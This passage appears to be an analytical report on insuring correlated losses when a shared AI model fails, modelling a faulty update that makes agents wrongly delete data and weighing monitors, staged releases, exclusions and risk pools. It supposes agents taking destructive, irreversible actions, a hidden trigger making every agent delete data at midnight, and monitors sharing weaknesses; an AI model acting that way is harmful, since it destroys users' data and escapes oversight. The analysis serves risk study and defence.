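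Nagaraj and Lee break down the expected harm from a single agent in a similar way, adapting a formula that banks use for loan losses. Their factors are the probability of a harmful action, its severity after any recovery, and the "blast radius", meaning how much the agent can reach.

The next table starts from the 14-day loss of $350 million and changes one input at a time. The input ranges are also assumptions, although a 34-day fault has a precedent in Claude Code's lower reasoning setting in 2026.

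| Input | Value in the 14-day case | Lower value and loss | Higher value and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that receive the update | 100% | 5%: $17.5 million | None |
| Days until the provider stops it | 14 | 2: $50 million | 34: $850 million |
| Tasks with an attempted wrong deletion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000: $35 million | 1 in 1,000: $3.5 billion |
| Agents with permission to delete | 40% | 10%: $88 million | 80%: $700 million |
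| Deletions that firms cannot restore | 25% | 5%: $70 million | 50%: $700 million |
| Cost per incident | $250,000 | $50,000: $70 million | $1 million: $1.4 billion |

Doubling any input doubles the loss, so the most important input is the one an insurer could misjudge by the largest factor, which in this table is the rate of attempted wrong deletions. The calculation leaves out the 300 deletions a day that firms can undo. If each costs $5,000 in staff time, they would add only 6% to the total.

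Multiplying average inputs can understate the average loss, because bad values tend to occur together. For example, a fault that stays hidden for weeks may outlast the backups that could have repaired the damage. Suppose half of faulty updates last 2 days and leave 10% of deletions permanent, while the other half last 26 days and leave 40% permanent. The averages are still 14 days and 25%, but the average loss is $530 million instead of $350 million.

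Nagaraj and Lee find a larger effect in a simulation of customer-service agents under attack. The attack makes harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach at the same time. Multiplying the average factors gives an expected loss of $838 per customer session, but the simulation's true figure is $1,775. These parameters are illustrative too, but an insurer that estimated each input separately would make the same kind of mistake.

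### What determines the time to detection

A provider usually learns about permanent losses from its customers. Suppose one affected firm in ten reports its loss, and the provider recognises a pattern after 20 reports. If firms notice missing data at once, the provider receives 10 reports a day and stops the update after two days. If firms take 12 days to notice, the twentieth report arrives on day 14. This delay alone raises the loss from $50 million to $350 million.

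It also determines how much a more severe fault would cost. If the update destroyed data ten times as often and firms noticed immediately, the provider would have its 20 reports within five hours. There would again be about 200 incidents, because the provider would be alerted sooner. But with a 12-day delay, there would be about 12,200 incidents, costing $3 billion.

The most dangerous fault for an insurer is therefore one whose damage is serious and slow to appear. A deleted customer database might prompt a call within the hour, but deleted tax records might go unnoticed until the next audit. Trout and colleagues propose addressing silent failures with software around the agent that detects anomalies and makes the agent's actions easier to observe. In the example, such software could report attempted deletions as well as permanent losses, giving the provider ten times as many events to learn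 from.

### Testing the remedies

A staged release that limits the update to 5% of firms for two days keeps the loss to $2.5 million only if the provider recognises the fault in that time. Together, the 2,500 firms in the first stage would normally have a 1% chance of even one incident over two days, so ten incidents should be an unmistakable warning. But if one affected firm in ten reports its loss, the provider can expect a single report and has a 37% chance of receiving none.

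If firms take 12 days to notice, a two-day first stage does not reduce the loss. The provider hears no complaints, releases the update to everyone and receives its twentieth report on about day 16. By then there have been 1,400 incidents, the same number as without the first stage. A 14-day first stage would limit the loss to $17.5 million, but only if the provider investigated the first report instead of waiting for 20. It would also delay every harmless improvement by two weeks, which could be a serious problem if an update fixes a security flaw.

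Testing before release could catch this fault, but the provider would need to run about 30,000 realistic tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempted deletion. A person or program would also have to recognise that the deletion was wrong.

Rolling back to the previous version took OpenAI about a day in the GPT-4o case. In the example, cutting the rollback from a day to an hour would save about $24 million, while noticing the fault 12 days sooner would save $300 million. A fast rollback is most valuable to a provider that already detects faults quickly.

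A backup model from a second provider doesn't help until the firm learns of the fault. If the firm learns of it on day 14, when the provider stops the update, the backup will have prevented none of the $350 million loss.

The second model would be more useful as a check on the first. Suppose a model from another provider must approve every deletion, and it blocks nine out of ten wrong ones. The 14-day loss falls to $35 million, even if nobody discovers the fault any sooner. The faulty update does not reach the second model, although both models might misread the same ambiguous instruction.

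Adding monitors helps less if they share weaknesses. Nagaraj and Lee show that correlated errors limit the benefit of adding monitors just as correlated losses limit the benefit of diversifying a portfolio. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of monitors is only as good as two independent ones. If the monitors all read the same activity log, one false log can mislead all of them.

If permissions are narrowed so that only 10% of agents can delete data, instead of 40%, the 14-day loss falls to about $88 million. This works from the first minute and does not depend on anyone noticing the fault. But people must then do some of the work that agents did before.

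The loss reductions from narrower permissions and the other remedies also multiply. With a 14-day first stage and only 10% of agents able to delete, the loss is about $4.4 million, one-eightieth of the original figure. However, a single provider can decide to stage a release, while thousands of firms would have to decide to narrow permissions.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that firms will invest too little in prevention when a compromised agent can infect others, because each firm ignores the danger it creates for other firms. In the bad-update example, nothing spreads between firms, so each firm gets the full benefit of its own precautions. It may still take too few if it underestimates the risk or expects insurance to pay.

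Trout and colleagues propose "circuit-breakers" that would slow or isolate groups of agents when their behaviour becomes abnormal, much as stock exchanges halt trading. They present this as research to fund rather than a system ready for use.

Suppose that stopping all the agents for a day costs each firm $1,000, or $50 million in total. A halt two days into a fault would prevent the next 12 days of losses, which total $300 million. Halts would be worthwhile if at least one in six responded to a real fault. If the mechanism stopped only deletions and cost a tenth as much, one in 60 would be enough.

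Deciding when to trigger it is harder. If the agents make 100,000 legitimate deletions a day, the fault adds only 400 successful ones, an increase of 0.4% that ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. The mechanism would have to check whether deletions were appropriate, not just count them. A halt would also cause a visible outage at every firm, while the silent fault destroys data at only a few.

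### Can detection help when harm is irreversible?

Nagaraj and Lee take a much stronger position on detection. They argue that no amount of monitoring can reduce the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, because the monitor learns of the action only once it is complete. If such actions occur at an average rate Λ, the probability of at least one during a period *T* is

1 − *e*^(−Λ*T*)

The formula does not include the number of monitors or their response speed. The only way to reduce the probability is to lower Λ in advance by removing the agent's ability to take the action.

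This result holds only if nobody can change Λ while the agents are running. In the example, Λ after the update is 100 permanent losses per day, so the first loss comes after about 14 minutes on average, and at least one loss on the first day is practically certain. A monitor that detects the deletion afterwards cannot save that firm's data.

However, stopping the update does lower Λ from 100 a day to its normal level of 0.1. Stopping it after two days instead of 14 spares the firms 1,200 losses. Each loss is irreversible, but most have not happened yet when the first warning arrives. Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives the probability of at least one catastrophe, which is the right measure if a single catastrophe would be intolerable, but an insurer also needs to know how many claims will follow the first.

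Their argument works better if all the damage happens at once. They treat an accidental bad update as a single shock that hits the whole group at a time that does not depend on anyone's precautions. Suppose a hidden trigger makes every agent attempt a deletion at midnight. With the same permissions and backups, 5,000 firms permanently lose data, at a cost of $1.25 billion. Detecting this after two minutes is no better than detecting it after two days. Only measures taken beforehand, such as narrower permissions or better backups, could have reduced the loss.

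Nagaraj and Lee also prove a version for a single agent, which depends on a similar assumption. They model an agent that may make irreversible transfers of at least $50,000 and set a tolerance of $2,500 for the average loss in the worst 1% of customer sessions. In their worst case, 0.59% of sessions contain such a transfer. The average loss in the worst 1% must then be at least $50,000 × 0.59, or about $30,000, and in their simulation it is about $148,000. They conclude that the agent cannot be acceptable without a control that prevents the transfers.

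The proof assumes that human review can never stop a transfer, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if it can. With their figures, review would have to block more than 98% of the transfers to keep the loss within the tolerance. In an earlier simulation in the same monograph, reviewers can stop irreversible transfers and block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but about 660 transfers would still get through in a million sessions. Review can therefore prevent much of the harm, but perhaps not enough for a firm that handles millions of sessions.

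The disagreement is partly about what counts as prevention. Nagaraj and Lee include a delay before an action becomes final, along with confirmation steps and actions that take effect in stages. Such a delay is useful because it gives detection time to work. If the firms in the example could recover any deleted file for 30 days, a fault they discovered on day 14 would destroy nothing permanently. With a 7-day recovery period, the deletions from the first week would be permanent, and the loss would be $175 million.

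The recovery period must therefore be longer than the time needed to notice the fault and respond. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar condition for harm that builds gradually. In their example, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and reaches it after 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the drift, so it can intervene in time. If it checked every 30 seconds, it would need more than 17 minutes.

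For the bad update, monitoring and prevention work best together. An alarm cannot restore files that agents have permanently erased, so deleted files need a recovery period, but a 30-day period is useless if nobody notices the deletions for two months. Nagaraj and Lee are right that some protection must be in place before the fault occurs, but detection still matters when damage accumulates over days.

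### Why a faulty agent is not like a cloud outage

Cloud scenarios are a useful starting point for counting how many policyholders depend on one supplier, but they are much less useful for estimating what a faulty agent would cost. Firms notice an outage almost immediately because it stops work, and the losses end soon after service returns. A faulty agent keeps working and may do lasting damage for weeks.

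The bad update also distributes losses across firms differently than an outage would, which can change how much insurers pay. An outage that cost the 50,000 firms the same $350 million in total would typically cost each of them about $7,000. If each firm had to bear the first $25,000 of its own loss, insurers would pay nothing. But the bad update causes 1,400 losses of $250,000 each, so with the same deductible, insurers would pay $315 million, or 90% of the total.

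Waiting periods would not help much either, because a deletion can destroy data in a second while the firm's systems stay online. A waiting period might reduce a claim for income lost while the firm rebuilds its records, but it would not normally reduce a claim for the cost of rebuilding them.

An insurer also needs to know what each agent is allowed to do. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms whose agents only draft letters, and another covers 1,000 firms whose agents can delete customer records. All the firms use the same model and would lose service in the same outage, so a list of policyholders by model provider would show the same exposure for both insurers. But after the faulty update, the first insurer could expect no data-loss claims and the second about 70 in 14 days.

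Firms whose agents have the same permissions may still suffer different kinds of harm. If the update makes the model too prone to clean up records, one agent might delete old invoices, another might cancel unconfirmed orders, and a third might ask for approval because its instructions require it. The resulting claims could fall under several types of insurance. Nagaraj and Lee track different kinds of harm separately for a similar reason. Harms from a coding agent might be outages, lost data and weaker security, while those from an agent that triages patients would include physical harm.

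These differences can also make the total loss smaller. An outage affects every firm that needs the service, whereas a faulty agent may cause serious harm only under an unusual combination of task, instructions and permissions. The example assumes that 60% of agents cannot delete anything. If the true figure were 99%, the 14-day loss would fall below $9 million, less than a normal year's losses in the original example. An insurer that applied a cloud scenario without this information could therefore overestimate or underestimate the loss.

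### Where the $100 billion figure comes from

Trout and colleagues warn of a far larger disaster, with direct damage of about $100 billion and a cost to the US economy of several trillion dollars over five years. Under the scenario's assumptions, the bad update could not cause damage on that scale. Even if all 50,000 firms suffered one permanent loss each, the total would be $12.5 billion. To reach $100 billion, each firm would have to lose $2 million.

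Trout and colleagues give the $100 billion as a round figure, not as the result of a loss model, and refer readers to two older cyber scenarios. The first, from 2014, concerns a logic bomb (hidden code that causes damage when triggered), and the second, from 2015, concerns a cyberattack on the US power grid. Neither starts with an AI agent, a number of deployments or a faulty update, so the figure is little help in estimating how much firms could lose by sharing a model.

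Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion, including failures caused by concentration among AI suppliers. Their examples above that level are AI-enabled bioterrorism and humans losing control of advanced AI systems.

They name four ways the initial damage could grow into a wider slowdown. Insurers might suddenly withdraw cover, businesses might stop adopting AI, regulators might react harshly, and investors might pull their money out. They do not estimate how much each would contribute, so nobody can calculate from their figures how much of the loss would come from insurers withdrawing cover.

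Trout and colleagues' main precedent is the attacks of 11 September 2001. They put the total cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for lives lost and $42 billion for property, so the total was about 2.7 times those direct losses. At the same ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would mean a total cost of $270 billion, far less than several trillion.

A larger multiplier is possible. Trout and colleagues point out that the US economy depends heavily on AI investment, and that AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. They also think the damage after 2001 could have been much worse if the government had not intervened. These are reasons to expect a different ratio, but they do not establish that it would be more than ten times as high.

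The precedent does show how withdrawing insurance can stop other business. After the 2001 attacks, some airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects. But Trout and colleagues attribute most of the wider loss to consumer fear. If AI followed the same pattern, the withdrawal of insurance would worsen the slowdown but not be its main cause.

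Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes the $100 billion as a risk scenario, not a forecast. AIUC, the company behind the study, certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes reports that some people in the industry think the warnings may be exaggerated and point out that AIUC would benefit from more demand for specialist AI cover. That interest is a good reason to ask for the missing calculation, though it does not make the scenario wrong.

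Trout and colleagues do show their arithmetic for another large figure, the $200 billion that the US economy could lose over a decade if poor insurance slows the adoption of AI. AIUC started from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would raise US output by 5.4% over ten years. It then scaled that gain by the country's score for AI preparedness, which is actually 0.77, using 0.79 for a favourable case and 0.71 for an unfavourable one. The two cases differ by about $205 billion. AIUC chose the changes in the score to represent the possible influence of insurance. Because the estimate measures the effect of slow adoption, an insurer can't use it to estimate the damage from a shared failure.

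### Few other scenarios have numbers

Quantified scenarios for AI accumulation still seem rare. Trout and colleagues called for formal scenarios only in July 2026, echoing a call from the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee. They want each scenario to define the event and estimate the largest probable loss, the 1-in-100- or 1-in-250-year loss, and the capital that insurers would use up.

Nagaraj and Lee simulate customer-service agents and find that a single agent needs $2,245 of protection against the recoverable part of its extreme losses. In a group of 256 independent agents, the amount falls to $153 per agent. If all 256 share a model, it is $782 per agent, about five times the figure for independent agents. The simulation follows harm per customer session and does not include insurance policies, a release schedule or a time to detection, so it is not a loss scenario of this kind.

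Model providers could supply some of the missing inputs. They can count the tasks customers run and record how quickly each update reaches those customers, and they know how long past faults lasted. Trout and colleagues want insurers to work with providers to track policyholders' AI use. The firms using the models would still have to supply information about their backups and the cost of lost data.

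## What insurers say and what their contracts do

Insurers have no agreed loss model for a shared AI failure, but they already sell policies that might have to pay for one. Insurers and brokers publicly warn that such a failure could lead to thousands of simultaneous claims. Yet most of the policies exposed to AI agents have no terms that refer to AI, even though these contracts determine who would bear the loss.

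### Warnings from insurers and brokers

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, reports that the university's researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives. Like Trout and colleagues' taxonomy, the Zurich report distinguishes concentration, in which many organisations rely on the same supplier, from correlation, in which systems from different suppliers fail in similar ways. It sorts AI risks into four zones:

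- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover;
- losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once;
- errors that are hard to explain, where it is unclear who is liable;
- systemic losses whose causes and scale are almost impossible to determine in advance.

A faulty model update would belong in the second zone, but perhaps only after the provider had found the cause. Until then, each affected firm would see only an unexplained error, which fits the third zone.

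Interviews can show what executives worry about and which failures they plan for, but not how often a shared failure will occur or how many firms it will reach, because the people interviewed have never seen a large one. Colleagues at one insurer also read the same internal analyses. If the 36 Zurich executives' estimates of some probability had a correlation of 0.5, their average would be about as precise as the average from two independent experts.

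Zurich also has an interest in the answer. Leung and colleagues cite a ranking by the investment research firm Evercore ISI that puts Zurich among the insurers most exposed to AI losses. The report suggests that very large losses may need public-private solutions, and Zurich Insurance Group's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* similarly calls for collective solutions to concentration. Such schemes could leave taxpayers with losses that insurers would otherwise pay. The University of St.Gallen has a link to Zurich too, since it says one of its institutes is a partner in the insurer's AI laboratory. The warning may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond the interviews.

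Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake. An insurer can cap its loss from one company in the contract, but it doesn't know how many companies a provider's mistake will affect or how much each will lose. The number of losses alone doesn't explain the difference, because 10,000 losses of $40,000 also add up to $400 million.

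Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they benefit when clients take a new risk seriously. Leung and colleagues also build their analysis of shared models on Kalinich's remark, and Kalinich is one of three Aon employees who contributed to Trout and colleagues' report. The remark, the analysis and the report are therefore not three independent warnings.

Insurers may also be too relaxed about AI risk. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. This difference is at most weak evidence that insurers are too relaxed, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and underwriters may have selected the more careful firms.

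### Which AI losses insurers offer to cover

The most systematic study of insurers' positions, by Leung and colleagues, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 forms of coverage and exclusion: 14 AI insurance products and endorsements (amendments to standard policies), six older types of insurance, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether insurers' public materials included the threat, excluded it or left its status unclear.

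In 969 combinations, the public materials took no position or gave too little evidence. Of the other 461, 243 (about 53%) offered cover, 28% were unclear and 20% excluded the threat. The study gives a product with very few customers the same weight as one that thousands of firms buy, so the 53% does not measure the share of AI losses that insurance would pay. Four products, from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 combinations with cover.

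The study also relies on marketing material. If a product page mentions hallucination (a model's confident invention of false information), Leung and colleagues count it as covered, even though conditions in the policy may remove most of the cover. They therefore call their count an upper bound on the cover that outsiders can observe.

They found no public product that covers losses accumulating across insurers' clients when a widely used foundation model fails. Even for a single policyholder's claim, it was at best unclear whether AIUC's policy, a policy from the Lloyd's insurer Apollo, or ordinary cyber insurance would cover such a failure.

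The study shows that nobody openly advertises cover for losses across many businesses after a shared AI failure, but it doesn't rule out that some contracts would pay. The 26 items are policies for individual businesses, or exclusions from them, and a policy for one business would never cover losses across thousands of others. An insurer normally gets that protection from reinsurance, in which another insurer agrees to pay part of its losses. Reinsurance contracts are mostly private, and the study did not examine any. Trout and colleagues report that insurers pass on about half of all cyber premiums to reinsurers, so some existing reinsurance contracts might already cover such losses.

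### Exclusions and unintended cover

A policy can cover an AI loss without mentioning AI. If a firm's professional liability policy covers mistakes in the firm's work, it may also cover a mistake by the firm's AI agent. Insurers call this silent cover. Silent cover caused trouble after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, when firms claimed for cyber damage under policies that insurers had not designed for it. Lloyd's then required insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses.

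Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. They also call this exposure invisible, so the figure must be rough. The main accumulation problem is that one faulty update could lead to claims under cyber, professional liability and directors' liability policies at the same insurer. If the three departments each accept up to $50 million of AI losses without knowing about the others' exposure, the insurer could lose $150 million.

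Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability coverage. Its definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content or responses, which is broad enough to include agents. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have submitted, according to Trout and colleagues.

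These filings are better evidence than interviews in one respect, because an insurer that excludes a risk gives up business. But they are weak evidence of concern about accumulation, because an exclusion for all generative AI also applies to ordinary losses that are unrelated to one another, and an insurer might want it only because it has no data for setting a price.

An exclusion aimed at accumulation would remove coverage only for losses that start with the model provider. Trout and colleagues recommend such an exclusion and say insurers already exclude large outages at model providers. A month earlier, Leung and colleagues had listed exclusions for provider failures among the changes they expected next. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and probably sees more contracts than outside researchers do, but their report doesn't cite a specific policy.

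Such an exclusion could be very hard to apply. If an agent pays a supplier twice, the model may have made the mistake, or the firm may have given the agent confusing instructions. To find out, an investigator might have to replay the task and check the firm's data and instructions. Trout and colleagues accept that few claims will be large enough to justify this work.

That is a serious weakness, because a shared fault may cause thousands of small claims. If an investigation costs $50,000, no insurer will investigate each of 10,000 claims of $40,000. An insurer could investigate a sample or rely on the provider's own account of the fault, but it would still have to show that the fault caused each loss, since some claimants would have made a double payment anyway.

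A broad exclusion could also remove coverage the customer thought it had bought. Hallucination is among the threats that AI policies most often cover, and Leung and colleagues rate it as insurable partly because separate deployments often hallucinate independently. But their examples of shared-model failures include an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain requests, and a claim from that update would look the same as an ordinary hallucination claim. An insurer that covers hallucinations without excluding provider faults has therefore accepted some accumulation risk. If it instead excludes every hallucination that originates in the model, it may have few hallucinations left to cover.

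### Limits and the meaning of one event

Low limits are the other main protection. Trout and colleagues report that policies designed for AI currently pay up to $50 million. Such a limit protects an insurer against a disaster at one large customer, but much less against many moderate losses. In the earlier bad-update example, 1,400 firms each lost $250,000 and insurers paid $315 million after deductibles. A limit of $50 million, or even $1 million, would not reduce that amount.

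A sub-limit, a lower limit for one type of loss, would reduce what insurers pay. If each policy paid at most $50,000 for losses caused by a model provider, the insurers' bill would fall to $70 million. The firms would bear the other $245 million, and the insurers would again have to establish which losses the provider had caused.

Munich Re's aiSure product backs the performance guarantees that companies selling AI systems give their customers. Leung and colleagues point out that premiums rise with use, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports could reveal several systems deteriorating together. These features help Munich Re limit its own accumulated exposure, but they don't provide cover for the whole market.

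Payment can also depend on whether the contract treats several losses as one. Many policies contain aggregation clauses, which combine related losses into a single claim. Suppose an agent gives wrong advice to 40 customers, and the policy pays up to $1 million per claim after a $25,000 deductible. If the clause combines the 40 losses, one deductible and one $1 million limit apply to all of them together; otherwise, each loss has its own deductible and limit.

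| Loss per customer | Payment if there are 40 claims | Payment if there is one claim |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $3 million | $1 million |
| $20,000 | $0 | $775,000 |

Combining the losses helps the insurer when they are large, because one limit applies to all of them, and helps the policyholder when they are small, who then pays only one deductible. Wording such as "related errors" leaves room for dispute. A similar dispute followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state what links losses, for example whether similar hallucinations caused by the same bad dataset count as one loss.

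An insurer's survival after a shared failure can also depend on whether its reinsurance contract treats the losses as one event. Suppose one insurer paid the whole $315 million in the bad-update example, and its reinsurance covers losses above $50 million per event. If the faulty update counts as one event, the reinsurer pays $265 million. If each deletion is a separate event, the reinsurer pays nothing, because no single deletion costs close to $50 million. To recover the $265 million, the insurer would need good evidence that the deletions had a shared cause, which claims records often lack.

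### Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying

Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report which found that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions.

This is compatible with the filings described by Leung and colleagues and by Trout and colleagues, because the filings mainly concern other types of insurance, such as general, directors' and professional liability. An insurer may reasonably exclude AI from general liability policies while still covering it in cyber policies, where its staff know more about software failures.

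If general liability insurers exclude agents' mistakes and cyber insurers confirm that they cover them, cyber insurers will bear more of the cost of a shared failure. They already cover cloud outages and widespread attacks, some of which could also disable or corrupt AI agents. Clearer wording would let them count this exposure before a loss, but they would have to lower their limits or sell fewer policies to reduce it.

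The Zurich report treats rising premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. The new exclusions seem to fit that description, but an exclusion may only move a risk from one policy to another. Low limits are normal for a new product, so falling limits on AI policies that have been sold for several years would be a clearer warning.

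### Is a shared failure uninsurable?

Leung and colleagues argue that ordinary private insurance cannot cover the failure of a widely used model, because losses would not be independent, the maximum loss would be unlimited, and customers would not pay the necessary premium. Trout and colleagues judge accumulation risk from AI to be "currently low or manageable through exclusions". They expect it to grow quickly, but think insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and contract wording.

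The forecast by Trout and colleagues could come true while the risk that worries Leung and colleagues remained uninsured. The billions in that forecast refer to the total cover that one large company could buy by combining policies from several insurers. Twenty policies of $50 million would reach $1 billion, and all 20 could exclude failures at model providers, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now.

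An exclusion leaves the loss with the insurer's customer, so it doesn't reduce the risk to the economy. Trout and colleagues also place more than 90% of the exposure in policies that have no exclusions to protect the insurer. Their judgement that the risk is manageable therefore depends mainly on the risk being low. They argue that most deployments are still narrow and the market is young, but they give no loss estimate. They report that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, so a judgement based on narrow deployments could soon be out of date.

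Each group has said what evidence would count for or against its view. Leung and colleagues say that a provider failure with widespread losses but little disruption to the insurance market would count against theirs. The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 weren't failures of this kind, because they reached many users but caused no known large losses. Trout and colleagues' forecast will be easier to check in 2030, if people look at the exclusions as well as the limits.

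### The maximum loss has a limit, but a high one

Most insurance contracts limit the maximum loss, because an insurer chooses how many policies to sell and how much each can pay. If it sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million annual limit, it can't owe more than $1 billion a year under those limits, however badly a model fails. Leung and colleagues are therefore wrong, for most insurance contracts, to claim that the maximum loss is unbounded because a large and growing number of firms use the same models.

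A policy's limit doesn't always cap what the insurer pays. Standard US general liability policies pay legal defence costs on top of the limit, and one firm may be able to claim under several policies. Silent cover also makes the total hard to calculate, because the insurer doesn't know which policies to include. The insurer can fix this by reading and rewriting its contracts, so a maximum loss it can't yet calculate is a different problem from a loss with no maximum.

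The combined limit across the market may be too high to be reassuring. If 50,000 firms each had a $1 million policy, insurers could owe $50 billion. Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover above that level. The $350 million loss in the 14-day bad-update example is less than 1% of $50 billion.

Whether customers could afford the cover depends on the share of policyholders who might claim at the same time. Suppose an insurer offers each firm $100,000 of cover for failures at a model provider, and investors want a return of 8% a year on the capital behind it. The next table leaves out expected claims and running costs.

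| Share of policyholders who might claim together | Capital needed per policy | Annual cost of that capital |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $1,600 |
| 3% | $3,000 | $240 |

Few firms would pay more than $8,000 a year for $100,000 of cover, but many might pay a few hundred dollars. Leung and colleagues are right about affordability if nearly every customer of a failed model would claim. A failure like the bad update, in which fewer than 3% of firms lost data, would be insurable at a normal price. The dispute over insurability is therefore largely about reach, the share of a failed model's customers who would claim, which nobody has measured. An insurer that can't rule out a high reach may have to charge for it anyway, which could keep the cover off the market even if the true reach is low.

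### Who could carry the remaining risk

Insurers would not need a new institution to cover a loss the size of the bad-update example. They paid $315 million in that case, about 2% of the $16 billion they collect each year in cyber premiums worldwide. Pools, bonds and government support become relevant for losses many times larger, or for cover that individual insurers refuse to sell.

Leung and colleagues compare several arrangements by the obstacle each one removes. An arrangement also needs a trigger, the condition under which it pays.

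| Arrangement | Obstacle it removes | Possible trigger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual pool owned by its members | Cover costs too much or is unavailable | Members' claims for agreed types of AI incident | Members may all use the same model |
| Reinsurance pool shared by insurers | One insurer can't carry a correlated loss | Total claims from a named incident at a provider | Deciding which claims belong to the incident |
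| Catastrophe bond | Insurers have too little capital for extreme losses | A provider outage, rollback or suspension, or total claims above a threshold | The payment may not match the loss |
| Government backstop | Private capital can't carry the largest losses | Official certification and a minimum total insured loss | Firms and insurers may take less care |

In a mutual pool, firms with similar risks insure one another, keep the routine losses and buy outside protection for extreme ones. Firms that use the same AI model are poorly placed to share losses from its failures, because one failure can hit many of them at once. Suppose 500 hospitals that use the same model each contribute $20,000 a year, giving the pool $10 million. If a faulty update in the first year costs 100 of them $250,000 each, the losses total $25 million and the pool is $15 million short. To cover the gap, it would need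 reinsurance, large reserves or the right to collect more from its members afterwards.

Trout and colleagues propose a different kind of mutual, in which the companies that build the most advanced models insure each other against catastrophes. They cite as a precedent the US nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which helped enforce safety standards among its members. Model companies could likewise inspect one another's release procedures, which hospitals can't do. But three providers dominate the market, so the pool would have few large members. The pool would also compensate a model's users only if the provider were legally responsible for their losses. Providers already promise to cover some copyright claims against customers, but Leung and colleagues note that providers won't accept unlimited liability for everything their customers do with a model.

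A reinsurance pool would spread a large loss across insurers so that it didn't bankrupt the one with the most affected customers. The pool wouldn't make the losses independent if every insurer's customers use the same model, so Leung and colleagues are only partly right that it addresses the lack of independence.

The trigger would require insurers to connect claims to an incident at a provider. This might be simple after a widely reported outage, but after a silent fault they could argue for years about which wrong payments and missing files it caused. Insurers with few affected customers would have a reason to keep the count low.

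**Catastrophe bonds.** Investors in a catastrophe bond receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified event occurs. The issuer holds their money from the start, so the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether they can pay. This makes the protection expensive, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues.

Leung and colleagues blame the absence of AI catastrophe bonds on the lack of an accepted payout trigger. For example, a bond triggered by a 24-hour outage would have paid nothing for Anthropic's faults of August 2025, because the models kept answering. One triggered by a provider restoring an earlier model would have paid after OpenAI's GPT-4o reversal, even though that caused no known large insured loss. A trigger based on total claims would match insurers' losses better, but investors would have to wait for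 the claims and trust the insurers' account of what caused them.

Investors may also find AI bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. A hurricane rarely affects the whole stock market, so hurricane bonds help diversify an investor's portfolio. A severe AI failure could trigger the bond and lower the value of technology shares at the same time.

A government can act as a backstop by paying losses that would exhaust private capital. In the US nuclear scheme, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI catastrophes and argue that private insurers would offer more cover if they knew where their responsibility ended.

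If insurers and firms know the government will pay, insurers may also charge too little and firms may take too few precautions. Leung and colleagues rate this danger as higher for a backstop than for any other arrangement they consider, and say a backstop would need deductibles and rules against free-riding. They expect a backstop to be the last of these arrangements to form, because no AI loss has yet been large enough to create political pressure for one.

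The design of a government insurance scheme makes a large difference. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance programme as a subsidy that may have encouraged carelessness, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government modest net revenue. A government that commits to covering losses before a disaster can require premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. If it waits until afterwards, it may have to rescue firms and insurers that never paid for protection.
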